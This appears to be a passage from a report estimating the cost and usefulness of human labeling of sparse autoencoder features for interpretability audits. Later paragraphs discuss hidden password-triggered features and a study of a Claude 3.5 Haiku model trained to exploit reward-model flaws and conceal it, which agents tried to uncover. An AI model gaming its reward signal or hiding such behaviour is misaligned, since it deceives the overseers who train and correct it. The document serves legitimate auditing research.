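In the same study, the researchers limited the size of one circuit to keep the labeling manageable. The circuit matches verbs to their subjects across a relative clause. They raised the minimum effect a feature needed to be included, which left 86 features and error terms that accounted for only about 21% of the model's performance. A larger circuit would have explained more of the performance, but it would also have needed more labels.

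Labeling on demand also can't reveal a danger that nobody has thought to test for. A feature that fires only on a secret password is inactive in any investigation that doesn't include the password. Researchers can search for a concept by running the model on texts about it and labeling the features that respond, but Meng and colleagues note that such searches depend on people's guesses about what to look for. Storing the labels would at least let later investigations start with more of the dictionary done.

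### One label for a group of neighbors

If many features respond to nearly the same thing, people could label them together. Software would group the features by how similar their directions are or how often they fire on the same texts. A labeler would then read excerpts for several features in a group and write one label for all of them.

Labeling features in groups of ten would reduce the number of labels needed for 12 million features to 1.2 million. A group has more varied material than a single feature, so each label would take longer. If three people each spent 20 minutes on a group instead of 10, the total would be 1.2 million hours and $18 million, a fifth of the usual cost. Groups of 100 would take 120,000 hours if the time per group stayed the same, though it probably wouldn't.

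Labeling features as a group is less precise. The eleven San Francisco features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would share the label "San Francisco", which splitting had made too broad for any one of them. That might be enough for someone who wants to know what the city's features contribute to an answer, but someone looking for the one feature about a particular street would have to read the group's features again.

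A bad grouping would do more harm than a broad label. If one feature in a group of ten doesn't belong, and the labeler reads excerpts from only three, there is a 70% chance that the labeler will miss it and give it a false label. This is especially worrying for dangerous features, which may be close to harmless ones on the same subject. For example, a feature for making a toxin could easily end up in a group about chemistry.

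Direction is also an unreliable guide to meaning. Meng and colleagues report pairs of features with almost the same label whose directions are nearly at right angles. Their trained model labeled two features "recent events and time" and "recent events", although their cosine similarity is only 0.18. The features it labeled "lessons learned" and "lessons" have a similarity of 0.09. Grouping by direction would separate these pairs, so software should also compare when the features fire.

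No study appears to have measured how much time people save by labeling a group of features together, or how often the group's label is wrong for a member. Tjuatja and Neubig used clustering and a language model to sort their features into broader "meta features" that made the results easier to understand. But they grouped the features by their labels, so they had to label them first and saved no work.

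A safer way to use groups would be to label each feature separately but give all the neighboring features to the same person. EleutherAI proposes using texts that activate similar features as difficult test cases. A labeler with ten neighboring features would already have such texts on the screen, and would see at once that one feature responds to "the" in mathematics and another to "the" in legal writing. If the first feature took ten minutes and each of the others six, the group would take 64 minutes instead of 100. These times are guesses, but a pilot study could easily measure them.

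### Who needs every feature labeled

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks, gives the main argument for covering every feature. Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers could one day list all of a model's features and then make claims about every one, for example that none takes part in deliberate deception. Labels for 99% of the features would not support such a claim, because an exception could be in the other 1%.

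Labeling every feature in a dictionary might still not reveal everything dangerous that a model represents. Even the largest dictionaries leave out much of what a model represents, and the model might represent a dangerous plan as a combination of individually harmless features. At the 2.8% error rate for three careful people, 12 million labels would also include about 336,000 mistakes, and about three of every 100 dangerous features would be mislabeled.

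Even a correct label may be weak evidence of danger. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they warn against reading much into the existence of these features. A model has to represent lying to understand a novel about a liar. Labeling every feature would therefore give researchers a list of features to investigate, but they would still need experiments to find out when the model uses them to deceive someone.

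Other researchers doubt that dictionaries are useful enough to justify the effort. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported results from a practical test, detecting harmful requests from users. Classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's features did worse on unfamiliar kinds of data than a simple linear classifier trained directly on the model's activity. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

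This result matters most to people who already know what they want to detect, because they can collect examples and train a classifier without labeling a dictionary. Elhage and colleagues wanted a list of features so that researchers could find dangers they had not anticipated. A test with a known target doesn't measure how well a dictionary helps with that.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could find the cause of a model's odd behavior using different sets of tools. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause even without access to the training data, but a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any of the sets of tools.

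The dictionary had features for some of the model's habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. It didn't show what connected them, which was that the model knew about the flaws and exploited them. The researchers had trained the dictionary on general text, without the documents that taught the model about the flaws. In an earlier study, agents could succeed when the dictionary's training text included those documents. If the dictionary had no clear feature for the connection, better labels would probably not have helped much.

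This was one model with one implanted goal, and the same paper gives a reason to keep sparse autoencoders. Text from a natural language autoencoder can describe things that aren't in the activity. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary has less room for such additions because it only applies simple linear operations to the activity. Models may also contain information that they can't express in words, such as the trigger for a hidden behavior.

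Interest in dictionaries has continued. Google DeepMind published the large Gemma Scope 2 collection later in 2025, and a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool". That is an opinion in a preliminary report and does not address the negative results. Neither side appears to have tested whether labeling every feature finds dangers that a search requiring less labor would miss.

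Having humans label every feature therefore makes the most sense for someone who has to argue that something is absent from a dictionary and doesn't trust language models to search for it. Someone repairing a known fault can label one circuit, and someone comparing dictionaries can label a sample. Searching by topic requires a label on every feature, but machine labels would usually be good enough, because the searcher can check the few results that look relevant.

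### Savings without machine labels

All the methods that reduce the number of features people have to label can work without machine labels. Random sampling needs only a random number generator. The effect calculation behind SHIFT needs the model under study, but it doesn't need a language model to interpret the features. Grouping can use the features' directions and activations, without any text from a model.

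Simple programs can also label some features by rule. EleutherAI looked for features whose strongest activations involve 20 or fewer different tokens. It then placed each of those tokens after 19 random ones and checked whether the feature still fired. If the feature fires nearly every time, the surrounding words don't matter and the list of tokens is enough of a label. EleutherAI found that a substantial share of features in the early layers of GPT-2 were of this kind, though a middle layer might have fewer of them. If they made up 10% of a 12-million-feature dictionary, the program would save 600,000 hours.

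How strict the rule should be depends on the reason for it. A project that only wants an independent check on machine labels could still let a language model find test excerpts, because people would make the judgments. If the project distrusts the language model more deeply, it could use ordinary text search instead, since the model might leave out revealing excerpts, but people would then have to read more uninformative text.

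A modest project without machine labels might cover 100 circuit investigations, each with 67 features, and a random sample of 10,000 features. If no feature appeared twice, people would write tested labels for 16,700 features in 8,350 hours. With the overhead factor of 1.6 for a short project, 48 full-time people could finish within the seven-week deadline for about $200,000 in wages. They would label about 0.14% of a dictionary with 12 million alive features.
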